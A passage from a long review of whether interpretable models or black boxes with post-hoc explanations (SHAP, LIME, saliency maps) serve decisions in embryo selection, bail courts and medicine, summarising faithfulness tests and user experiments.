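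Its AUC for live birth is 0.83 on a test set that includes embryos the clinic had marked "avoid", and 0.70 among transferred embryos only. The relevant figure is 0.70, which is slightly higher than iDAScore's 0.66 in the Rome study. But unlike iDAScore, this model uses the mother's age, which is the same for all of a patient's embryos, so part of the 0.70 may not help choose among them. The data also come from a single hospital, whose clinics often transferred embryos on day 2 or 3.

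Knittel and colleagues did not try a simpler model on the same measurements, so it is unclear what XGBoost adds. They could find out without recruiting more patients. A points table or a GAM fitted to the same embryos would complete the 2021 design, and its AUC among transferred embryos would show how much accuracy is lost by making the last step readable. Fitting iDAScore or a similar network to the same videos would show how much is lost by reducing a video to named measurements.

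### A trial of one kind of model against the other

If the retrospective results were close, a randomised trial could compare the black-box model with the interpretable one. Clinics could run both models on every patient and randomise only the patients for whom the models choose different embryos. Randomising every patient would be wasteful, because the models would often choose the same embryo.

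Suppose that the models disagree for a third of patients, as iDAScore and the embryologists did, and that they are equally good, with a pregnancy rate of about 45%. A margin of five points across all patients corresponds to 15 points among those for whom the models disagree. For an 80% chance of showing noninferiority, a trial that randomised only those patients would need about 350 of them, and would have to screen about 1,050 patients to find them. A trial that randomised everyone would need about 3,100 patients.

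The researchers should follow each patient until she gives birth or has no embryos left, and record the number of transfers and months as well as births. They would also have to keep the same version of each model throughout. Illingworth and colleagues did this with the first version of iDAScore, and Vitrolife has since released a second.

Such a trial would compare the models' choices without human intervention. Testing whether a readable model helps embryologists catch its errors would require a second comparison, in which embryologists see the output of one model or the other and make the final choice themselves.

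## Do explanations added afterwards describe what the model does?

EmbryoProfiler shows embryologists a SHAP bar for each group of features, but an XGBoost model calculates the score. Tests of whether such explanations match the model's calculation have had mixed results. The explanations often roughly identify which variables most affect the model's predictions across many cases. They are much less reliable about a single case, especially about what would have changed the prediction.

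*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with separating plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its prediction. A judge can tell whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but finding out whether it is faithful requires testing the model.

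### How the four methods work

LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one case. For the 22-year-old defendant with two prior offences, the program takes four steps:

1. It invents many variants of the defendant, such as a person of 24 with one prior offence.
2. It runs the black box on each variant to get a risk.
3. It gives more weight to the variants that are most like the defendant.
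4. It fits a weighted sum of the variables to these risks.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. A weight of 4 for prior offences means that, among similar people, one more offence is associated with a predicted risk about 4 percentage points higher. The weights depend on who counts as similar. If the black box's predicted risk drops sharply at age 25, variants aged 21 to 23 will show no effect of age, while variants aged up to 30 will show a large one.

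SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for the share of variable *j* among *d* variables:

φ(*j*) = Σ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! × [v(*J* and *j*) − v(*J*)].

The sum runs over every set *J* of the other variables, and |*J*| is the number of variables in the set. v(*J*) is the average prediction when the variables in *J* keep the defendant's values and the rest take values from the data. The formula is equivalent to fixing the variables at the defendant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in v when *j* is fixed.

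With two variables there are only two orders. Suppose a black box gives these risks, and a quarter of the people in the data fall into each cell:

| | Fewer than two prior offences | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or older | 18% | 22% |
| Under 25 | 30% | 50% |

The average risk is 30% and the defendant's is 50%, so SHAP has 20 points to divide. Fixing age first moves the average from 30% to 40%, and fixing prior offences then moves it to 50%, which gives 10 points to each. In the other order, prior offences move the average from 30% to 36% and age moves it from 36% to 50%. The averages are

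age: (10 + 14) / 2 = 12 points
prior offences: (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 points.

With 20 variables there are over a million sets to consider, so the general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, estimates the values from a sample.

SHAP gives age 12 points by comparing the defendant with the average person in the data, not with the same defendant at a different age. If the defendant were 25, the risk would fall by 28 points, from 50% to 22%.

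A saliency map usually starts from a gradient, which measures how much the model's score for a label such as "dog" would change if one pixel changed slightly. The program calculates this for every pixel and colours the image accordingly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several refinements. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the picture changes step by step from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. GradCAM works on the coarse grid in the network's last convolutional layer, and Guided BackProp discards negative values as it works back through the network.

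For a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for the smallest change that reverses the decision. If the court treats risks above 40% as high, either being 25 or having one prior offence would make the defendant low-risk. The designer's weighting of years against offences determines which change counts as smaller. Günther and colleagues note that the search is usually a heuristic, so it may not find the smallest change.

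### Does every explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the black box in every case, it would be an equivalent model that people could read, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and a defendant cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong for him.

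This argument works well against surrogate models, which make a prediction for every case, but it is weaker against explanations that cover less. For example, "At 25, the risk would have been 22%" leaves out nearly everything else about the black box in the table, but it is exactly true of that model, and anyone who can run the model can confirm it.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends inexact explanations by comparing them with idealisations in science. Physicists can learn a lot about motion from models that ignore friction. On this view, a simplified account of a black box can also give real understanding, if people know where it differs from the black box. The paper adds that an interpretable model is itself a simplified account of the world.

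The proviso is hard to meet because a judge who reads a list of LIME weights doesn't know where they stop applying, whereas a physicist who leaves out friction knows it is missing and can estimate its effect. The comparison with interpretable models also misses a difference that matters to the defendant. A rule list may oversimplify the causes of crime and so predict wrongly, but the rule it used is still the true reason for the prediction.

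An explanation can also leave out so much that it is useless. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same. Both show which pixels were relevant to the network, but not how those pixels could support either label.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that even a completely faithful explanation of a reliable model doesn't show that the world works as the model does. A faithful account of the pneumonia networks would have shown that asthma lowers the predicted risk. A reader could have wrongly concluded from this that asthma protects patients, and readers of a GAM can make the same mistake.

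### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, using variables that included race, age and criminal history. Race still predicted the scores after adjusting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Rudin objects that the linear model may have used race where COMPAS used other information.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a black box uses only age and gives 8 points at 20, 4 at 30 and 2 at 40. The data contain two Black defendants, aged 20 and 40, and two white defendants, both aged 30. An analyst fits this surrogate:

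score = 4 + 1 (if Black) − 0.3 × (age − 30).

| Defendant | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 20 | 8 | 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 |
| Black, 40 | 2 | 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 |
| White, 30 (two people) | 4 | 4 |

The surrogate reproduces every score the black box gives, but its formula adds a point for being Black, although the black box never uses race. The true effect of age is a curve, which a straight line can't fit, and the point for race happens to correct the error. Matching a model's predictions is therefore not enough to show which variables the model uses.

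Testing the surrogate on new cases would expose the mistake. For a white 20-year-old defendant, the black box gives 8 points and the surrogate gives 7. A simpler test is to change only the race on a form and run the black box again. ProPublica couldn't do that because COMPAS is secret.

Rudin says only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history, and the example doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race. Such a score could still be higher on average for Black defendants. People may object to that, but it would be a different fault from using race directly.

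### Saliency maps of networks that know nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drawing a new map at each stage. A network with random weights can only guess, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal.

The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. The maps from Guided BackProp, and from a method that combines it with GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird in one photograph remained visible, but the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the label stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone looking only at the map's brightness could easily miss this change.

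The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the strokes in a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. An edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model, produced pictures that looked much like some of the saliency maps.

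*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of saliency methods for time series, cites a 2021 finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the test's result depends on the distribution of the data, so researchers shouldn't compare methods on this test alone. The test is most useful for ruling methods out. A radiologist has good reason to reject a map that looks the same for an untrained network, but a map that differs may still be wrong.

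### Explanations that disagree

A bank that applies two explanation methods to the same loan refusal may get two different reasons for it. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen the methods give conflicting explanations. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted towards granting it.

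Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For one dataset, they trained a neural network to predict, from seven facts about a defendant, whether COMPAS had rated that person high-risk. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven facts in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked patches of an image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels with almost no correlation (0.001).

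SHAP and LIME can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. A defendant with an average number of prior offences can have a SHAP value near zero for that variable, even though LIME correctly finds that one more offence would raise the predicted risk a lot. The harm comes when a bank or court presents one method's ranking of the variables as "the reasons". In a separate survey about how data scientists settled such disagreements, 86% of their answers amounted to either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing.

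Disagreement between explanations was at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression on both tabular datasets. If that pattern is general, explanations are least consistent for the models that are hardest to understand without them.

### Models built to mislead

LIME and SHAP run the black box on invented cases, some of which are unlike any real person. SHAP might combine an age of 19 with 30 prior offences. The model's output for such a person affects the explanation but no actual decision. A company could exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not invented ones. Krishna et al. and Günther et al. both cite experiments in which researchers fooled LIME and SHAP.

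Günther and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case where two variables are always equal in the data, someone can change a model's SHAP values without changing its predictions for real cases. This is possible because SHAP also uses combinations of values that never occur.

A hospital has little reason to produce misleading explanations of its own model. The risk is greater when a seller supplies both a secret model and its explanations, and a buyer who can't inspect the model can't easily detect the deception.

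### Why an attribution may not predict the effect of a change

People often use attributions to infer what would happen if a variable changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment.

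Such conclusions can be badly wrong. Suppose the four risks in the earlier table were different:

| | Fewer than two prior offences | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or older | 70% | 30% |
| Under 25 | 10% | 50% |

The average is now 40%. Fixing age first lowers it by 10 points, to 30%. Fixing age second raises it by 10 points, from 40% to 50%. SHAP averages these two changes, so the value for age is zero, even though the defendant's predicted risk would fall from 50% to 30% if the defendant were 25.

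Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen with a broad class of models and methods. The theorem has four conditions:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a set of baseline cases.
- When a model only adds up one curve per variable, as a GAM does, each variable's attribution depends only on its own curve.
- The kind of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size usually are.
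- The variable can take a range of values around the case, and some baseline cases lie outside that range.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet the first two conditions. Under all four, take any two ways the model might behave near the case, such as a risk that rises with income and one that falls. For any rule that uses only the attribution to tell them apart,

guaranteed chance of recognising a rise + guaranteed chance of recognising a fall ≤ 1.

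Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by showing that, for any local behaviour and any attribution, they can build a model that has both. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore share an attribution.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for the models people train in practice. To test this, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to infer whether raising a variable slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the variable. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

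As a remedy, they suggest changing the input and running the model. One run is enough to find out what risk the model would predict at age 25, but broader questions take more runs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the models that react to a ten-pixel watermark, without false alarms, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. This requires access to the model, which a defendant facing a secret score doesn't have.

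Günther and colleagues call a single explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model could treat other people. A SHAP value or a gradient rules out none of them if the model can be arbitrarily complex, but it does rule some out if the model is a tree of limited depth or its slope can change only slowly. They conjecture that explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple.

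Their result applies even to a GAM whose curves can jump anywhere. A SHAP value gives the height of the age curve at 22, relative to the average, but not its height at 25. The full graph shows both. Requiring an explanation to show how the model behaves near the applicant is a very strict standard, since few trained models are as jagged as the ones in the proofs. But a lender could partly meet it by reporting, along with the attribution, how much the prediction changes when the applicant's details change slightly.

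Attributing predictions to groups of features may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed.

### Explaining a model whose answer is known

Researchers can check these explanations directly on an interpretable model, because they can see how it actually makes its predictions. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, fitted an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) to a survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had had a heart attack. They then ran KernelSHAP and LIME on the EBM as if it were a black box, and compared how each method ranked the variables with the EBM's true ranking.

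KernelSHAP put about 94% of pairs of variables in the right order with 500 samples and 86% with 25. LIME stayed at about 81% however many samples it used, and its ten most important variables included only about six of the true ten. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right, so both methods captured some real information. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes critics' view that any match between an explanation and a black box's reasoning is a matter of chance, but that view goes further than this evidence allows.

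Results also vary with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations of many models that had nearly equal accuracy. On housing data, SHAP and LIME each failed the paper's faithfulness test 6% of the time. On wine data, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

### Rebuilding the predictions from the explanations

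The most favourable recent evidence comes from Selbæk and Hammer's *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026). They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its variables, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from that explanation. They used 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks.

The researchers used SHAP and LIME to explain many cases, then averaged the attributions into one curve per variable. They also tested partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE), which produce curves directly. A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction if everyone had a certain value, such as an age of 22. ALE builds its curve from small changes around people's actual values. Adding up a method's curves gives a prediction for a new case, with only the overall level fitted.

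| Predictor | AUC for the real outcome | Variation in the black box's predictions reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 | |
| GAM fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 | |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 80% |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 70% |
| Weighted sum fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 | |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 | 71% |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 54% |

The AUCs can come only from the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, while the last column covers all 13. Scrambling the curves made the rebuilt predictions worse than using the black box's average output, so the intact curves contained information about the model.

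The last column measures faithfulness better than predictive accuracy does, because two unrelated models can both predict well. The SHAP curves kept about 95% of the black box's advantage over guessing, but a plain weighted sum with no connection to the black box kept 92%. In the last column, even SHAP missed a fifth of the variation. LIME's low score there was partly due to scale, since letting the program rescale its curves raised the share from 54% to 76%.

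None of these figures shows whether an individual's explanation is right, because averaging removes what is particular to that individual. In the first table of risks, age has a SHAP value of 12 for the defendant and 8 for another person under 25 with fewer prior offences. The age curve averages these to 10 for both. The curve for prior offences similarly has 6 instead of the defendant's 8. Rebuilding the defendant's risk from the two curves therefore gives 30 + 10 + 6 = 46%, instead of the model's 50%.

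Using the defendant's own attributions wouldn't test them either, because SHAP values always add up to the prediction. Attributions of 30, 12 and 8 add up to 50%, but so do 30, 1 and 19, which are false. Selbæk and Hammer warn against a similar construction for this reason.

Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's position, because a black box with explanations keeps its higher accuracy and conveys nearly as much as a GAM. On these data, the GAM would make about 19 more mistakes per 1,000 people than the black box, under the assumptions used earlier for the hospital fall score. But they attribute the black box's advantage to combinations of variables, which separate curves can't show, so the explanations leave out the part of the model that makes it more accurate.

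Their GAM also had no terms for pairs of variables, and such terms might have narrowed the gap. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' survey data, the EBM, which can include them, had an AUC of 0.843, and the best of nine other models had 0.844. Selbæk and Hammer also removed a dataset on which partial dependence had failed so badly for one model that it dominated the averages. They report this, but the averages therefore exclude the worst failure.

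Selbæk and Hammer then tested the scores that researchers use to rate explanations, by damaging explanations and checking whether each score got worse. Two scores that reward concentrating on a few variables rated the damaged version better about two times in three. A third, called infidelity, usually rated an explanation with scrambled curves better than the intact one. Two other established scores and Selbæk and Hammer's own measure correctly rated the damaged version worse at least 95% of the time. A hospital that buys a model with a high "explanation quality" score should therefore ask which score the seller used.

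### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network compute, instead of inferring it from inputs and outputs. This could avoid some of the problems above, because they can switch off a part of the network and check whether the output changes as they expected.

In one success of this kind, researchers used a sparse language model's circuit to predict an error the model makes with brackets. But a search for circuits produced one for a nonsense task, which shows that an account of a network's internals can also be unfaithful.

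Both results come from small language models, and it is unclear whether the approach would do better than SHAP or LIME on the networks that hospitals and lenders use. Researchers could compare the methods directly by using each one to predict how the same network will respond to a set of changes, such as removing a chest drain from an X-ray, and then running the network to see which predictions were right.

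## Do people make better decisions with a model they can read?

An explanation of a model can be completely faithful and still not help the judge or doctor who reads it. The case for interpretable models depends on readers noticing a model's mistakes and combining its predictions with what they know. Experiments give little support for this when people decide one case at a time. Users have generally done no better when they could see how the model worked than when they couldn't, and seeing it has sometimes made them worse at catching its large errors. Developers and auditors, who can study a model at length before anyone uses it, probably benefit more from being able to read it.

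Reviews often pool studies of readable models with studies of post-hoc explanations. The two should be considered separately, because a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, and a user may then be right to ignore it.

### Apartment prices with the formula in view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 Americans recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum, and the researchers varied whether it used two variables or eight and whether participants could see the weights. The two-variable version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. For all but one unusual apartment, every version gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

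In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten New York apartments and then priced twelve new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-variable formula guessed its predictions much better than the others, by about 0.9 standard deviations when calculated from the test statistics. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-variable version. They should have followed it more, because the model alone was more accurate than the average participant.

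The researchers ended the experiment with two unusual apartments. For a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model came closest to the true price. The model valued an invented one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than those who couldn't, by about 0.19 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, the difference was about 0.34 standard deviations.

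The third experiment changed the order. Participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction. People moved about as far with the visible two-variable model as with the hidden eight-variable one. This time, seeing the weights did not make it harder for people to correct the predictions for odd apartments.

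In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, people who could see the model's weights again corrected it less, by more than a third of a standard deviation, but the difference was not significant among those who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team thinks a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment itself. That would also explain why, in the first two experiments, the visible eight-variable model produced the worst results on ordinary apartments.

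The participants were lay people who spent a short time on a task with nothing at stake. The "black box" was the same simple weighted sum as the readable model, with its weights hidden. The experiments therefore test what a screen should show, and provide little evidence about how people would use a model made of 500 boosted trees.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) did use a real black box. They gave 168 people who worked in education models that predict which pupils will fail, and 168 who worked in real estate models that predict which houses are worth at least $645,000. Each person saw one interpretable model (a decision tree or a weighted sum) and one random forest, with or without SHAP values. They had to predict the model's output for one case and name its most important variable.

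On average, people did no better with the interpretable models on either task, and they found those models more confusing. Many who saw the tree assumed that the variable at the top was the most important, which wasn't always true. But each comparison used about 160 answers per group, so the study could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Everyone also saw a general ranking of the variables, which revealed part of how the black box worked. And a teacher can often guess that the model will predict "fail" for a pupil with several earlier failures without understanding the model. Bell and colleagues measured understanding, so their results don't show which model would lead to better decisions about tutoring.

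Readers also need to know what the variables mean. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood each variable in two datasets. From the ten most useful variables, they then built models using the five that people understood best. The models stayed accurate, but the researchers have not yet tested whether users benefit.

### Clinicians and judges with readable models

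The most encouraging result comes from Barnett and colleagues, who tested their prototype network for EEG on eight clinicians who were not EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with the network's help. Half the clinicians had the help first. Average accuracy was 47% alone and 71% with help, and every clinician did better with it. They also spent longer on each recording when they had help, 32 seconds instead of 25, so they were not simply clicking on the network's answer.

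The screen showed a bar chart of the network's predictions next to a similar recording from its stored examples. No group saw the bar chart alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much the similar recording helped. An equally accurate black box might have helped as much. The researchers also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, and five of the 13 invited participants did not complete both stages.

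*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on real decisions in a bail court in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. It has nine inputs with whole-number weights, so it is the kind of scoring system Rudin favours. The score came with a recommendation to demand cash bail or to release the person without a deposit.

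Nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it, but randomly assigning cases lets researchers compare how often the judge demands cash unnecessarily with and without the score. Suppose the judge has the score in 1,000 cases and not in another 1,000. In the first group, 580 people go free without a deposit and cause no trouble, compared with 600 in the second. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble if released without cash bail, so the judge must have demanded cash from about 20 more of them in the first group. Researchers can directly count the other kind of mistake, which is releasing someone who then offends or misses court.

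In the real trial, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases with the score and 69.9% of the 943 cases without it, where the judge did not see the recommendation. The error rate did not change. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found some signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky.

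A trial of this size could have missed a change of several percentage points in the error rate. It also compared a readable score with no score, so it can't show whether a black box would have done better or worse. The score itself may have been the problem, because its recommendations were harsher than the judge's, and following them every time would have produced more mistakes than the judge made alone.

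Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on judges and risk scores and concluded that the scores have had modest effects at most. Judges often override the recommendations, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing score shrank over time. The review found no sign of over-reliance, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think its findings should ease fears of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Afnan and colleagues had a similar fear about doctors, which they called "machine paternalism". However, making a score readable does not help judges who ignore it.

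Overriding a score helps only if the judge knows something useful that the score leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and others, in which a minority did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. In another study, judges often treated low-risk people as high-risk when the current charge was serious. A judge who could read the score still would not learn from it how much weight such facts deserve, as with the kidnapping charge that COMPAS left out.

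### Black boxes with explanations

The largest experiment with clinicians tested heat maps over chest X-rays. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI predictions and six with them, including three where the researchers had deliberately biased the model. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to also see heat maps explaining the model's predictions.

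Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. It changed as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered about 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect or undone more than half of the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some heat maps plainly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, yet clinicians who could see this still did badly.

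The table also gives a rough idea of how common such bias would have to be before the AI did more harm than good. If a share *x* of patients get biased predictions, the benefit and harm of the AI without explanations are equal when 2.9(1 − *x*) = 11.3*x*, or *x* = 20%. With explanations, the figure is 33%. Both figures depend on small differences that may be due to chance, and they come from written cases rather than real patients. The experiment also did not test a model with readable rules, such as "if the patient is over 80, predict pneumonia", which would be harder to miss than a mark on a heat map.

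An explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive, an effect that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the "white box paradox". Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission test questions. The researchers picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words LIME identified as most important.

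On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they also saw the words behind its answer. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either, and explanations written by a person did no better. With beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews did not show this pattern, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

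Specialists, too, may gain little from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

Some experiments did find that explanations help. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, had 4,302 lay people classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. Lay people may have more to learn from an explanation than a neurosurgeon does. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a gain, but all the advice in that study was correct, so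 anything that made people more willing to agree with it would have raised their accuracy.

Developers of medical software seldom test whether explanations change users' decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies, of which two showed explanations to users and none measured the effect of explanations on decisions. Knittel and colleagues tried EmbryoProfiler with practitioners only in case studies and did not compare which embryos the practitioners would choose with and without it.

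### Learning when to trust the advice

Most experiments end before participants can learn when a model goes wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Participants in the typical study saw about 30 cases in one session and were never told the right answers.

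Berger's team measured, in standard deviations, how much better or worse a person and model did together than whichever did better alone. The difference was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11) when people saw explanations but no outcomes, and +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) when they saw both. The second figure comes from only 24 of 370 results, and no study randomly assigned people to see outcomes.

The figure also doesn't isolate what the explanations contributed. Bansal's participants learned the right answer after every item, and they did better than the AI alone whether or not they saw explanations. But there seems to be room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculated that the best possible use of explanations in two earlier experiments with text could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% and 15% over the AI's prediction alone.

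People who make high-stakes decisions get little of this feedback. A judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Courts and lenders could let staff practise on old cases with known outcomes, including some that the model got wrong. It would be worth testing readable models and black boxes this way over several months, because users might come to know a short formula well enough to sense when it doesn't apply, and a 15-minute experiment is too short to detect that.

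### Finding faults before anyone uses the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team invented the three-bathroom apartment after reading the model's weights. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the team could see where it would fail. Many participants had the same number on their screens and missed its importance. The researchers were looking for a fault and could imagine any apartment, whereas each participant had one apartment to price.

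This difference helps to reconcile the experiments with the success of the pneumonia GAM, whose readers were examining the model rather than treating a patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a similar case in intensive care, where a model predicted hospital deaths from many variables and a closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. A doctor at the bedside might find that prediction convincing, but a developer can see that it would go wrong if the pattern of visits changed, and can remove the variable.

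Developers can use post-hoc explanations this way too. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends comparing the variables that contribute most to correct predictions with those that contribute most to wrong ones. Each clinician in Jabbour's experiment saw only three biased predictions, but someone who looked through several hundred heat maps would be much more likely to notice that the model kept marking bones. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, complain that most explanation methods aren't designed for a particular user or purpose, which makes it hard to say whether they work.

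The evidence about developers is weaker in one respect, because it consists mainly of success stories. People report the faults they found by reading a model, but not the faults they missed or the hours they spent finding nothing. A fair test would plant known faults in several models, give developers either a readable model or a black box with explanations, and count how many faults each group found in a day. A third group should be able only to run the black box on cases they choose, since anyone who tried a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms would have discovered the fault without seeing the model's weights.

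## When is a tested black box judged good enough?

Experiments have found little benefit to users from seeing how a model works, so it may make more sense to judge a model by its results. Several philosophers and doctors think a black box is acceptable if good tests show it works. Their best evidence in medicine is a large Swedish trial of breast screening, in which radiologists found more cancers with a black box than without one. The trial can't show whether the software will do as well after an update, on another make of machine or for every group of women.

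### Treatments that nobody could explain

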